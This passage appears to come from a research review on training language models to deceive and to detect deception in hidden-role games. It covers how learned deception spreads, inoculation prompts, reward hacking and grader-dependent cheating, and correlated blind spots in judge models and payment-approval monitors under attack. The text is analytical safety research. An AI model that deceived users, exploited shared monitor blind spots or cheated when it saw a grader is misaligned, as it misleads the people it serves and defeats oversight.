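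A developer who counted only outright lies would record a large improvement, but users would gain much less. Someone who hears only about a faulty bag's sturdy fabric may still buy it and, unlike someone told that it has no known faults, can't later point to a false statement.

The deceiver role is an obvious possible cause of this shift, because hidden players win more often when nobody can refute them. But practice as a detector could have the same effect by teaching the model which claims give a speaker away. Many kinds of reinforcement learning on conversation might also make answers vaguer. He and colleagues did not train any models on only one role or on conversations without deception, so their results cannot distinguish between these explanations. They also did not run AI-LieDar on the self-play models.

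Two details weaken the headline result that reinforcement learning cut outright falsification from 47 to 31 per cent. The 31 per cent figure comes from update 240, by which time the model had started to fail in unfamiliar games. At update 180, the better checkpoint, the rate was 40 per cent. Imitation alone had also already cut the rate from 62 to 47 per cent, about as much as all 240 updates of reinforcement learning did.

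### Does deception transfer better than honesty?

Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evolving Deception* that deceptive strategies carry over to new tasks better than honest ones.

In their experiment, two agents compete for a contract. Each has a private profile of its real abilities, costs and timelines, and the client sees only what the agents say. GPT-4o plays the client, and a second copy, which can see the profiles, counts deceptive claims. After a session, an agent reads the record, reflects on it and rewrites its own instructions once. The researchers let some agents reflect freely and steered others towards honesty or deception.

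The rewritten instructions led to more deception even when the prompt did not mention it. After one revision, GPT-5's win rate rose from 6 to 48 per cent, and the share of its turns with deceptive content rose from 64 to 78 per cent. Ying and colleagues then took strategies that agents had developed in one scenario and tried them in nine others. Gemini and Qwen won every time with deception-guided strategies, while Qwen won 67 per cent of the time with an honesty-guided one.

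This is weaker evidence about honesty than it appears, because both strategies being compared involved deception. In the main experiment, Gemini and Kimi made more than five distinct deceptive claims per session under honesty guidance, compared with fewer than four after reflecting freely, although they made them in a smaller share of turns. The gap between 67 and 100 per cent is also only three scenarios out of nine.

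More importantly for training, the agents' weights never changed, so deleting the new instructions would restore the original agent. The experiment can show that a model can describe a misleading strategy generally enough to use it in another contest, but not that rewarding a model for deception under one system prompt makes it more deceptive under another.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Ying and colleagues changed the scenario but kept GPT-4o as the client. The hidden players in the study by He and colleagues also did well in unfamiliar games while Gemma remained their opponent, and the players' gains disappeared only when the opponent changed. Learned deception may carry over to new tasks more easily than to new listeners. Testing Ying and colleagues' strategies on a different client would check this directly.

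In their study, a deceptive instruction also seemed to affect detection. When asked, the agents admitted all of their own deceptive sessions after free or honesty-guided reflection, but after deception-guided reflection Gemini admitted 67 per cent and Qwen 70 per cent. Ying and colleagues interpret this as the agents rationalising their lies, but an agent instructed to mislead may instead recognise a lie and decline to admit it.

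### Why deception and detection need separate scores

During reinforcement learning, the overall win rate of He and colleagues' model against Qwen3.8-27B across all six games rose from 39 to 47 per cent. The whole gain came from playing on the majority side, so the higher overall rate does not mean the model improved on both sides.

The separate impostor and crewmate ratings in the *Among Us* study by Golechha and Garriga-Alonso avoid this problem. They use the Elo system, borrowed from chess. An impostor with rating *R*, facing crewmates whose ratings average *C*, has an expected chance of winning of

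*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*C* − *R*)/400))

After the game, the impostor's rating changes by 32 × (*S* − *E*), where *S* is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. An impostor rated 1,600 against crewmates averaging 1,500 should win 64 per cent of the time (*E* = 0.64), so a win adds about 12 points and a loss takes away about 20.

Newer models tend to have higher deception ratings, but their detection ratings show no such trend. A larger model is not always better at both roles either. In 400 games between two models, the much larger Llama-3.3-70B did better as an impostor, while Phi-4 did better as a crewmate. The ratings measure what a model can do when a game requires it, but, as Golechha and Garriga-Alonso point out, they do not measure how willing it is to deceive elsewhere.

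The gap doesn't always favour deception. He, Zhou and Sap also rated each side separately. In Resistance, GPT-5-mini had the highest majority-side rating of ten models (1296), largely because it kept spies off the teams it proposed, but it was only average as a spy (1076). Qwen2.5-3B was also average as a spy (1050) but had the lowest majority-side rating (603).

A separate rating for each side still measures winning, which depends on more than lying or spotting lies. *WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) scores individual statements instead. After each speech in a game of Werewolf, the speaker privately records whether it was deceptive, and every listener guesses. The listeners were right 52 per cent of the time, little better than chance, and they flagged the truth-seeking Seer as deceptive about as often as the werewolves. The study gives inconsistent figures for how often models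 deceived (31 per cent of werewolf turns in the summary, but 56 of 74 werewolf statements in the detailed results), so its method is more useful than its rates. The method does, however, rely on speakers to report their own deception honestly.

### Training each skill by itself

Zhang and colleagues trained detection and persuasion in separate runs. In the persuasion task, the model played the Minion in One Night Werewolf, who knows who the werewolf is and wins if the werewolf wins. This training rewarded the deceiver role directly, because the model earned reward when the other players voted for an innocent player it had chosen. The share of votes for the Minion's target rose by 29 percentage points for DeepSeek-7B and 12 for Qwen2.5-7B, but by only 2 to 6 for three other models.

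Training to name the werewolves helped more evenly, with gains of about 9 to 21 points across the same five models. DeepSeek-7B improved least at this task and most at steering votes. The two scores measure different things, so they are not directly comparable, but the contrast is what one would expect if the skills were partly separate.

Persuasion without good detection can hurt a team. In a test that changed only the prompts, Zhang and colleagues told village players to plan how to influence others, to state their beliefs about hidden roles, or to do both. Qwen3-4B's village won 21 per cent of games with neither instruction, 12 per cent with only the influence instruction, 30 per cent with only the belief instruction and 34 per cent with both. A persuasive villager who suspects the wrong player can lead the village to execute that player. The speech-copying villagers in He and colleagues'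 study run the same risk when their Seer guesses badly.

Zhang and colleagues did not test whether training a model as the Minion or as a werewolf detector made it better at the other role. When they later combined the two rewards in full games, the model played every role on one side against fixed opponents, so that no single update mixed the goals of opposing teams.

*Playing Along* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing whether one skill improves the other. In its task, an attacker tries to extract private information from a defender. For example, the attacker might know that Diana works in the Operations division and want to learn her department and team. The defender has to give a false answer that fits what the attacker already knows, without being told what that is.

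The researchers trained Qwen3-14B with a reward for fooling the attacker, a reward for correctly estimating the attacker's prior knowledge, or both. Rewarding only fooling raised the accuracy of the estimates from 13 to 35 per cent, while rewarding only accurate estimates raised the rate of fooling from 13 to 41 per cent. Using both rewards gave the best results on both measures.

This is direct evidence that practice at deceiving can improve a model's ability to read another mind, and that practice at reading another mind can improve its ability to deceive. But the model always played the deceiver. Working out what someone knows is also a different task from working out whether they are lying, and a Werewolf villager has to do both.

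### The comparison that is still missing

None of these studies separates the effect of training both roles from the effect of training one. He and colleagues varied how many seats the model controlled. Zhang and colleagues trained the two skills separately but did not test whether training one affected the other. Xiao and colleagues varied the reward within a single role. *AVCORP* (2026) describes a model trained only as a detector, on transcripts of the hidden-role game Avalon. It got better at identifying the hidden players round by round in games between humans, though its final verdicts did not improve consistently. The study had no comparable model that also learned to deceive.

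A clean experiment would compare four copies of one model. One would get no game training, one would practise only as a deceiver, one only as a detector, and one in both roles. All four would then try to catch the same outside deceivers and fool the same outside detectors. The copy trained in both roles should get as much detector practice as the detector-only copy, so that any difference in their miss rates comes from the added practice at deceiving. To control for the extra training time, a fifth copy should get the same detector practice and spend the remaining time on an unrelated task.

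Running AI-LieDar on all five copies would also help explain the shift from outright to partial lies. If the detector-only copy made the same shift, rewarding deception could not be the only cause.

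## Whether deception stays attached to its role prompt

A developer might train a model on Werewolf and then deploy it as a shop assistant, with a system prompt that mentions no game. Training may have taught the model to deceive only under the werewolf prompt, or it may have given the model a disposition to mislead that persists when it works as a shop assistant. Either could earn the same reward in training, so the reward alone does not determine which one the model learns.

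### Different lessons with the same score

In simplified notation, training tries to raise

*J*(*θ*) = Σ *w*(*p*) · E[*R* | *p*; *θ*]

where *w*(*p*) is the share of training that uses prompt *p*, and *R* is the reward. The shop prompt never appears in training, so its *w* is zero and nothing the model does in the shop affects *J*. The table shows three things the model could learn, assuming for simplicity that villagers do best by being honest.

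| What the model learns | As a werewolf | As a villager | In the shop | In the shop, told that sales earn a score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceive only when the prompt says "werewolf" | Deceives | Honest | Honest | Honest |
| Deceive unless the prompt says "villager" | Deceives | Honest | Deceives | Deceives |
| Deceive when it raises the score | Deceives | Honest | Honest | Deceives |

Training as a villager discourages a model from deceiving under every prompt, because a model that did so would lose its games as a villager. A model trained only as a deceiver would get no such correction. The correction is weak in practice, though, since the crewmates that Sarkar and colleagues trained often made up evidence against the true imposter and were rewarded for it.

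*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) simulates the simplest kind of learner, a table with separate probabilities for each prompt. Traits that went with high reward became more common and traits that went with low reward became rarer, but traits that appeared in no output could not change. No game of Werewolf contains a customer, so training on the game would not change how often such a learner lies to customers. A language model uses the same weights under every prompt, so training it to play a werewolf can have the side effect of changing how it behaves as a shop assistant, depending on how it generalises.

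Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, distinguishes two influences on which patterns of thinking a model learns. One is how much a pattern leads to behaviour that training reinforces, and the other is how likely the pattern was to begin with. When several patterns lead to the same reward, only the second can favour one over another. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether deception spreads beyond its role prompt.

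### Evidence that narrow training spreads

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to answer programming requests with insecure code. The users had not asked for security flaws, and the answers did not warn of them. The model then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, an effect the researchers named emergent misalignment. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment* that it praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Models with this broad misalignment scored 47.4 per cent on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, lower than the original model. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and one Qwen coding model.

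This result is a worrying precedent for the deceiver role, because handing over flawed code without a warning is itself close to deception. Even harmless lies in a party game might have a similar effect, since spread does not seem to require harmful training data. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 to express odd tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, and it too became more broadly misaligned. Training on popular tastes had no such effect.

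These experiments used supervised training, in which a model imitates examples. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a similar effect in November 2025 with reinforcement learning, the method that game training uses. Their models learned reward hacking, or earning a reward by a trick instead of doing the task, such as writing code that passes the given tests but fails on everything else. The misconduct spread beyond the coding tasks. Later training on human feedback left one model misaligned in some contexts and well behaved in others.

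Good behaviour can also spread. OpenAI researchers added a small amount of reinforcement learning on truthfulness, fairness and similar traits to a model's ordinary training. The model improved on 44 of 53 separate benchmarks, including tests of deception and honesty, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models...*. The conversations used to train these traits resembled ordinary use, unlike a game of Werewolf, so the result is better evidence that adding honest conversations to a two-role training run would help than that the game's lies would spread equally far.

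### Evidence that a prompt can contain it

Betley and colleagues also ran a control with the same insecure answers, but in which users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Models trained on these conversations showed no broad misalignment in the original tests. The answers were identical, so the difference must have come from what the request implied about the assistant, which was now doing as the user asked.

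A model can also learn to behave badly only when a cue is present. Tan and colleagues trained a model on 6,000 insecure answers to requests that contained a special marker and 6,000 secure answers to requests that did not. The model gave misaligned answers when the marker was present and ordinary answers when it was absent. Two-role training has the same form, with the werewolf prompt corresponding to the marker and the villager prompt to its absence.

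Inoculation prompting uses this effect deliberately. The developer tells the model in the training prompts to show the unwanted trait, then leaves that instruction out when people use the model. Tan and colleagues demonstrated this by training a model on maths answers that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters. When the training prompts included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. They argue that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, so training does less to change how the model behaves in general.

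How well the method works depends heavily on what the instruction describes. Training with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" almost eliminated the broad misalignment from insecure code, but the model still wrote insecure code without the instruction. An instruction that only mentioned writing code for users gave no protection. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, found that the best instructions were generally those that most strongly produced the unwanted behaviour before training. In four of the five cases they tested, the correlation was between 0.57 and 0.90. The method can also be sensitive to wording. To stop a model from learning to agree with users' wrong answers, they told it during training to behave as if the user's solution was correct. Changing the instruction's first word from "Behave" to "Respond"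 made it much less effective.

A werewolf prompt looks like a good inoculation by this standard, because even untrained models lie under it. This is a reason to expect the deceiver role to cause less spread than insecure code did. It also suggests that the prompt should state openly that the role involves misleading the other players, since a prompt that said only "win the game" would leave the lying unexplained. Tan et al. and Wichers et al. tested only supervised training, but MacDiarmid et al. found that inoculation substantially reduced misalignment under reinforcement learning too.

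### How wide the trigger becomes

Containment looks much less secure when test prompts resemble the training data. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the legitimate-purpose experiment, then asked the usual unrelated questions inside a message about preparing materials for a class. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) trained models on bad advice with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction, then tested them with and without that instruction. The table gives the percentages of misaligned answers from both studies.

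| Training | Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt resembling training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code for a legitimate purpose | GPT-4.1 | Near 0 | 7.1 |
| One-fifth insecure code, the rest ordinary chat | GPT-4o | Below 0.4 | 22.3 |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 ordinary chats | GPT-4o | Near 0 | 0.41 |
| Bad advice with inoculation | Qwen2.5-7B | 1.2 | 48.1 |

The effect varies between models. In the legitimate-purpose test, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 0.3 per cent of the time, compared with 7.1 per cent for GPT-4.1. The 48.1 per cent figure is also less surprising than it looks, because the test prompt openly calls for malice. Harmless prompts can have a similar effect, which is more troubling. Dubiński and colleagues found that "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" produced misaligned answers in a GPT-4.1 model trained on insecure code with inoculation, but not in the original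 model or in one trained on secure code.

Their trivia experiment comes closest to a role prompt for lying. They instructed GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions and to handle everything else truthfully and helpfully, then trained it on its wrong answers under the same instruction. With that instruction in place, the trained model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 11.6 per cent of the time, even though it had been told to answer them truthfully and helpfully. If the werewolf prompt works the same way, a model in the deceiver role may misbehave in ways that the game never rewarded.

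The source of the wrong answers also mattered. When they came from another model, Qwen3-32B, the rate under the training instruction rose to 21.6 per cent. When GPT-4.1 learned from its own answers, instructions that resembled the original or reversed its meaning triggered no misalignment. Reinforcement learning in games also trains a model on its own speeches, which should help keep the trigger narrow. But this may not apply to the Qwen3 models that Jiang and colleagues and He and colleagues trained on their games, because using a model's own answers helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B.

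It can be particularly hard to predict which prompts will bring back behaviour trained under a role-play prompt. In another test, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, along with 3,000 ordinary examples, under the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested without the instruction, seven of the ten models gave Hitler as their name in at most 1 per cent of replies, compared with 31 per cent for models trained without it. With the instruction, nearly every reply gave that name. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought the persona back at substantial rates. "When roleplaying, be funny!" had no effect on some copies of the model but produced the persona in 90 per cent of replies from others. A differently worded inoculation was much safer, since only prompts very close to it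 brought the persona back.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports similar results for an invented word that marks unsafe training data. Replacing the word with English synonyms, or negating the prompt that contained it, often still triggered misalignment. A developer therefore cannot assume that telling a model "you are not a werewolf" will stop it from deceiving.

Kwon and colleagues partly explain which prompts act as triggers. They recorded the model's internal activity just before it answered and measured how similar it was to the average activity in training. This similarity predicted the strength of a trigger better than similarity of wording did. For misalignment in the 7-billion-parameter model, the rank correlation was 0.89 for internal similarity and 0.67 for wording. In a second test, where the unwanted habit was writing in capitals, internal similarity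 reached 0.90, while similarity of wording was no use as a predictor (−0.24). The results are correlational and cover only Qwen2.5 models, but a developer could use the same measure to find which prompts planned for deployment are closest to the werewolf prompt, and test those for deception first.

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tests a possible fix, which restores the inoculation prompt and trains the model to answer as it would without that prompt. In a two-role model, applying this training to the werewolf prompt would also stop the model from playing the deceiver, so the developer would have to apply it only to similar prompts outside the game.

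### What training on many games would favour

A model trained on only one game can learn tricks that work nowhere else, such as claiming to be the Seer. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Variety may be one such pressure. *Physics of RL*, which describes a separate toy model, hypothesizes that more varied reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to start seeking reward for its own sake.

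A simple equation in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) helps to show why. If a behaviour appears in a fraction π of a model's outputs and earns an average advantage of *Ā*, each batch of training raises its log-weight by

*κη* · π · *Ā*

where *κη* is a constant of the training method. A lead of 1 in log-weight multiplies a behaviour's odds against a rival by about 2.7. A behaviour therefore grows faster when it is already common, when it earns more than the alternatives, and when more batches give the model a chance to use it.

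The following example uses invented numbers. Training lasts 1,000 batches, divided equally among *K* games. Each game has its own local trick, and one general strategy works in all of them. Every batch adds 0.01 to the log-weight of each strategy that works in that batch's game. The general strategy gains 10 in total, while each local trick gains only 10/*K*. If the general strategy starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 against each trick, its final log-odds are

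−ln 1,000 + 10(1 − 1/*K*)

| Number of games | General strategy's final share |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 13% |
| 4 | 64% |
| 10 | 89% |

The general strategy never got more reward than the local tricks in any single game, but it became dominant because the model could practise it in every game. Similarly, in the toy model in *Physics of RL*, sufficiently varied training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very unlikely at the start.

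If the model always played the hidden side, training on many deceptive games might favour a way of misleading people that works in any setting, such as avoiding claims that others can check. If it also played the detector, misleading people would not work in every role, but working out what the current prompt rewards and then doing that would. This strategy is the last row of the table of possible lessons, and learning it would loosen the tie between deception and any particular role prompt. The model would be honest in the shop until something in the conversation suggested that a sale would earn a score.

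An experiment at Anthropic produced a similar pattern with cheating. According to the Astral Codex Ten blog post *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, many of which encouraged cheating. The model cheated on other graded tasks, but it was no worse than the regular model on conduct tests that didn't involve hacking or grading. For instance, it refused to help with a terrorist plot. When the researchers added a prompt saying it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible, they could get it to do the things it had refused. The misconduct depended on signs of grading, which many different tasks shared.

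Evidence that ordinary reinforcement learning produces reward-seeking is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of training and taught them that their grader would reward one thing while their users or developers wanted another. The later versions were more likely to do what the grader would reward. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) describes a small replication on Olmo 3, an open model, that did not find this effect.

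Nobody has tested the prediction on deceptive games. He et al. saw their game-trained model shift towards partial lies outside the games, but they did not vary the number of training games. A direct test would be to train copies of one model on one, three and ten games, with the same total number of rounds, and compare how often each copy misled a customer with and without a mention of scoring.

### One model as attacker and defender

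*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents Self-RedTeam, a method that trains one set of weights as both attacker and defender in a setting other than party games. The attacker rewrites requests to try to make harmful ones look innocent and innocent ones look harmful. The defender answers, and a separate model judges whether the request and the answer were harmful and whether the defender refused. The attacker gets a higher reward when the defender gives a harmful answer, fails to refuse a harmful request or refuses a harmless one.

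The main experiments began with a version of Llama-3.1-8B modified to no longer refuse harmful requests. The table compares it with Meta's official model and with two versions whose training also included ordinary conversation. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Disguised attacks that succeed (WildJailbreak) | Openly harmful requests refused (XSTest) | TruthfulQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
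| Starting model | 99.1 | 29.0 | 36.0 |
| Official Llama | 67.5 | 94.0 | 37.2 |
| Trained only as defender | 43.2 | 87.1 | 36.0 |
| Trained in both roles | 24.0 | 81.4 | 35.7 |

Training in the attacker role did not make the model less safe overall on these tests. Disguised attacks succeeded far less often, and TruthfulQA accuracy barely changed. However, the starting model had few safeguards left to weaken, and the official Llama refused more of the openly harmful requests than the trained model did. Running the same training on the official model would better test whether the attacker role weakens existing safeguards.

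The comparison with the defender-only model is encouraging, but it doesn't isolate the effect of sharing weights. The defender-only model trained against a fixed set of attacks, while the model that played both roles faced attacks that changed as it improved. A separate attacker that kept adapting might have helped the defender just as much.

The clearest sign of influence between the roles was that the attacker sometimes refused to write harmful attacks. Liu, Jiang and colleagues see this as a safety benefit that emerged from sharing weights. They acknowledge that the model's remaining ability to write attacks could act as a backdoor, but consider the risk minimal because the defence is strong and developers can keep the attacker's prompt private. Keeping the prompt private may offer less protection than they suppose, because Dubiński and colleagues often triggered hidden behaviour with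 prompts that only resembled the original.

Like a liar, the attacker hides the purpose of a request from the model that has to judge it. But it doesn't have to conceal a team or maintain a story, and it can succeed with a confusing prompt that creates no false belief. The defender can give a safe answer without noticing the hidden purpose, so its success is not evidence that it has learned to detect deception.

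## Errors that deceiver and detector share

Even if a model lies only when prompted to play the werewolf, the same weights generate those lies and judge them when it plays the villager, so the two roles may share blind spots.

### Missing knowledge and selection

Some shared errors come from gaps or mistakes in what the model has learned. Suppose it has learned that only a real Seer would reveal itself on the first day. It then makes its false Seer claim on the first day when it plays a werewolf, and accepts such a claim when it plays a villager. A lie can also contain a mistake that the model misses in both roles. A werewolf posing as the Witch might say it has saved two players, although the Witch has only one healing potion. If the model never learned that rule, changing the role prompt won't supply it. An outside detector that has learned the rule could catch the lie.

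The other source of shared errors is selection. Training rewards the deceiver for lies that work, and in self-play a lie works when villagers running on the same weights fail to catch it. Each update therefore makes the kinds of lie the detector missed more common. The hidden players in He and colleagues' study seem to have adapted in this way to Gemma, their training opponent. In self-play the model is its own opponent, so its deceiver may learn the kinds of lie the model itself tends to miss.

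Self-play also puts pressure on the detector to correct shared errors, because it loses reward when a lie it missed makes the village lose the game. Whether the detector keeps up with the deceiver depends on how clearly the reward identifies the missed lie, and a win-loss reward identifies it poorly.

### The joint miss formula

Suppose one detector misses a share *p* of lies and another misses a share *q*. The correlation between their misses, *ρ*, is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if the detectors miss exactly the same lies. The share of lies that both miss is

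*P* = *pq* + *ρ*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*))

The first term, *pq*, is the share of lies that both detectors would miss if their errors were independent. The second is the covariance of their errors. If we score each detector 1 for a lie it misses and 0 for a lie it catches, the two detectors' scores have standard deviations √(*p*(1 − *p*)) and √(*q*(1 − *q*)), and their covariance is *ρ* times the product of these. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) uses the same covariance to study panels of language models that judge which of two answers is better.

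The table applies the formula to 100 lies and two detectors that each miss 20 per cent.

| Correlation | Lies both detectors miss | Lies the second catches, of the 20 that pass the first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 8 |
| 1 | 20 | 0 |

If two detectors each miss a share *p* of lies and their errors have correlation *ρ*, the second misses a share *p* + *ρ*(1 − *p*) of the lies that passed the first. With a miss rate of 20 per cent and a correlation of 0.5, that share is 60 per cent, three times the second detector's usual rate. The deceiver can act as the first detector. If a werewolf considers 100 lies and tells only the 20 that it would have believed, a villager that would miss 20 per cent of the full set misses 60 per cent of the lies it hears, given the same correlation.

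When two detectors have different miss rates, the correlation between their misses can be low even if the weaker detector misses every lie that the stronger one misses. For example, if one misses 10 per cent of lies and the other 40 per cent, the correlation can't exceed about 0.41. At that maximum, adding the weaker detector catches no additional lies.

### How selection changes the mix of lies

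In this invented example, a detector misses 10 per cent of false statements of fact and 60 per cent of baseless insinuations. The deceiver starts with 80 false statements and 20 insinuations. Because training rewards lies that the detector misses, the mix shifts to 20 false statements and 80 insinuations. The table shows the effect of adding one of two other detectors. The "twin" has the same miss rate as the original for each kind of lie, but its misses are otherwise unrelated to the original's. The "outsider" misses 20 per cent of both kinds.

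| Out of 100 lies | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Missed by the original detector | 20 | 50 |
| Missed by the original and the twin | 8 | 29 |
| Missed by the original and the outsider | 4 | 10 |

The original detector's miss rate rises from 20 to 50 per cent only because the deceiver now tells more of the lies that the detector is worse at catching. The detector still catches each kind of lie as often as before. The hidden players in He and colleagues' study made a similar shift, from false facts to baseless accusations.

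The correlation between the original and the twin falls from 0.25 to 0.16, even though they now miss more than three times as many of the same lies. A developer who tracked only the correlation would think the pair had become safer. Hossain and colleagues produced a similar effect with ten judges by reversing some of the reference labels to concentrate errors in a vulnerable group of judges. The correlation among the judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, but their majority decisions became less reliable. The number to track is therefore the share of lies that both detectors miss, measured again as the deceiver changes.

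### More capable models make more similar mistakes

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far models' mistakes overlap. Two accurate models will agree often simply because both are usually right, so the measure has to subtract the agreement expected by chance:

*κ* = (*c*_obs − *c*_exp) / (1 − *c*_exp)

Here *c*_obs is the observed agreement and *c*_exp is the agreement expected from independent models with the same accuracy. In the middle row of the 100-lie table, both detectors are wrong on 12 lies and both are right on 72, so they agree on 84 per cent. Independent detectors would agree on 68 per cent (4 + 64). This gives *κ* = (0.84 − 0.68)/0.32 = 0.5. *κ* always equals the correlation when the two miss rates are equal, as they are here.

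For multiple-choice questions, Goel and colleagues refine the measure in two ways and call the result CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement). Two models that choose different wrong answers no longer count as agreeing. CAPA also uses the probability each model gives to every option, so an answer with slightly more probability than the others counts differently from one with nearly all of it.

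The researchers then had nine models judge the written answers of 39 models without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. This is partly because better models both resemble the judges more and deserve higher marks. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 per cent of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct but only 67 per cent of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama was the more accurate model. Judges also favoured similar models from other developers, so recognising their own writing cannot fully explain the pattern. They may accept some wrong answers because they would have made the same mistakes, but the correlations do not establish the cause.

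Goel and colleagues studied 130 models and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Question difficulty explained little of this trend. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that errors are more correlated among more accurate models, and among models that share a developer or base architecture.

Newer models can make many of the same errors. Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on the same 400 pairs of answers. Each chose correctly 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. When one was wrong, another was wrong 64 per cent of the time, 7.7 times the rate expected if their errors were independent. Among five small open models, the average error correlation was 0.20.

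A weaker second detector may therefore add more than a stronger one. In the same study, six frontier models erred on about 11 per cent of pairs on average, and the small models on 34 per cent. The correlation between errors was 0.42 for frontier models from different companies, but only 0.07 for a frontier model and a small one. With these averages, the joint miss formula predicts that two frontier models would both err on about 5.3 per cent of pairs, and a frontier model and a small one on about 4.8 per cent. The advantage is slight, and a detector with the small models' error rate would probably raise many more false alarms.

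Adding more detectors of the same sort helps surprisingly little. For *k* judges with average correlation *ρ*, the number of independent votes they are worth is about

*n*_eff = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured an average correlation of 0.391 among nine judges from seven model families, which makes them equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Adding more such judges could not raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Shared difficulty explained only 7 to 14 per cent of the panel's shortfall in accuracy, depending on how finely Kohli grouped the items. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) reports that 32 judges supplied only about two effective votes on similar tasks.

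None of these tasks involved detecting deception. The results show that models often make the same mistakes even when no one is trying to exploit them, whereas a deceiver is trained to find mistakes it can exploit.

### Correlated failures under attack

Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, measured which detectors fail together under deliberate attack. The detectors, which the paper calls monitors, checked whether an AI agent's proposed payments were correct. Zanolini made twelve detectors from four small models of different families (Llama, Ministral, Qwen and Gemma). Each model served as three separate detectors, one reading the invoice e-mail, one the company's vendor record, and one the supplier's web portal.

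Zanolini set the hypotheses and the criteria for passing before querying any model. A pilot with 2,200 test items refuted the main hypothesis, so Zanolini wrote new hypotheses and tested them on 6,560 new items.

| Prediction for the new data | Result |
|---|---|
| Detectors that reliably approve the same fraud all read the same source | Supported |
| Some approval rule could stop every fraud and pass every correct payment under all the measured attacks | Failed |
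| Requiring approval from two sources blocks fewer correct payments than counting votes, at equal safety | Supported (0.9% against 7.4%) |
| Having a model family or source in common predicts joint failure better than family alone or errors on ordinary items | Supported |

The failed prediction matters because it was about the worst case. No rule for combining the twelve verdicts would have withstood every attack in the study. Adding a thirteenth detector, an ordinary program that compares payment details with the vendor record, made such a rule possible for the measured attacks.

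For each of the 66 pairs of detectors, Zanolini calculated how strongly their errors correlated under attack. The next table uses rank correlations to show how well different features of a pair predicted that figure.

| What the pair had in common | Pilot | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Same source | 0.746 | 0.698 |
| Same family or same source | 0.591 | 0.633 |
| Same family | −0.099 | 0.010 |
| Correlated errors on items without an attack | 0.135 | −0.113 |

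Each family contributed one model, so "same family" here means the same weights. Zanolini found that having the same weights barely predicted which detectors would fail together, while reading the same source predicted it strongly. For wrongly approved frauds alone, the figures were −0.208 for family and 0.771 for source.

This result is less reassuring for a two-role model than it looks. False evidence in one source could reach only the detectors that read it, so the design itself produced part of the source effect. More importantly, detectors with the same weights always read different sources, so no pair shared both weights and evidence. A two-role model playing Werewolf shares both, because the villagers and werewolves read the same conversation. The main exception is the Seer's private inspection, which works much like one of Zanolini's separate sources.

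In the last row, correlated errors on ordinary items did not predict which detectors would fail together under attack. This matters when selecting detectors, because a similarity score from a standard benchmark may be a poor guide to how two detectors will fare against a deceiver trained to get past one of them.

### One model checking twice

Most of these studies compare different models, and the pairs in Zanolini's study that share weights read different evidence. None measures how strongly errors correlate when the same weights are prompted as deceiver and as detector, so applying their figures to a two-role model is an extrapolation. The closest measurements come from models that do the same honest task twice.

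In *Social Chain of Thought*, Coburn, Sanner and Silver (2026) had one model play several medical specialists diagnosing the same patients. They compared the errors of two runs with the same specialist prompt, then changed the prompt, the temperature (which controls how random the model's wording is) or both.

| Model | What differed between the two runs | Correlation of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B | Nothing | 0.690 |
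| Qwen-2.5-32B | Temperature | 0.677 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | Specialist | 0.648 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | Specialist and temperature | 0.652 |
| Gemma-4 MoE | Nothing | 0.667 |
| Gemma-4 MoE | Specialist | 0.644 |

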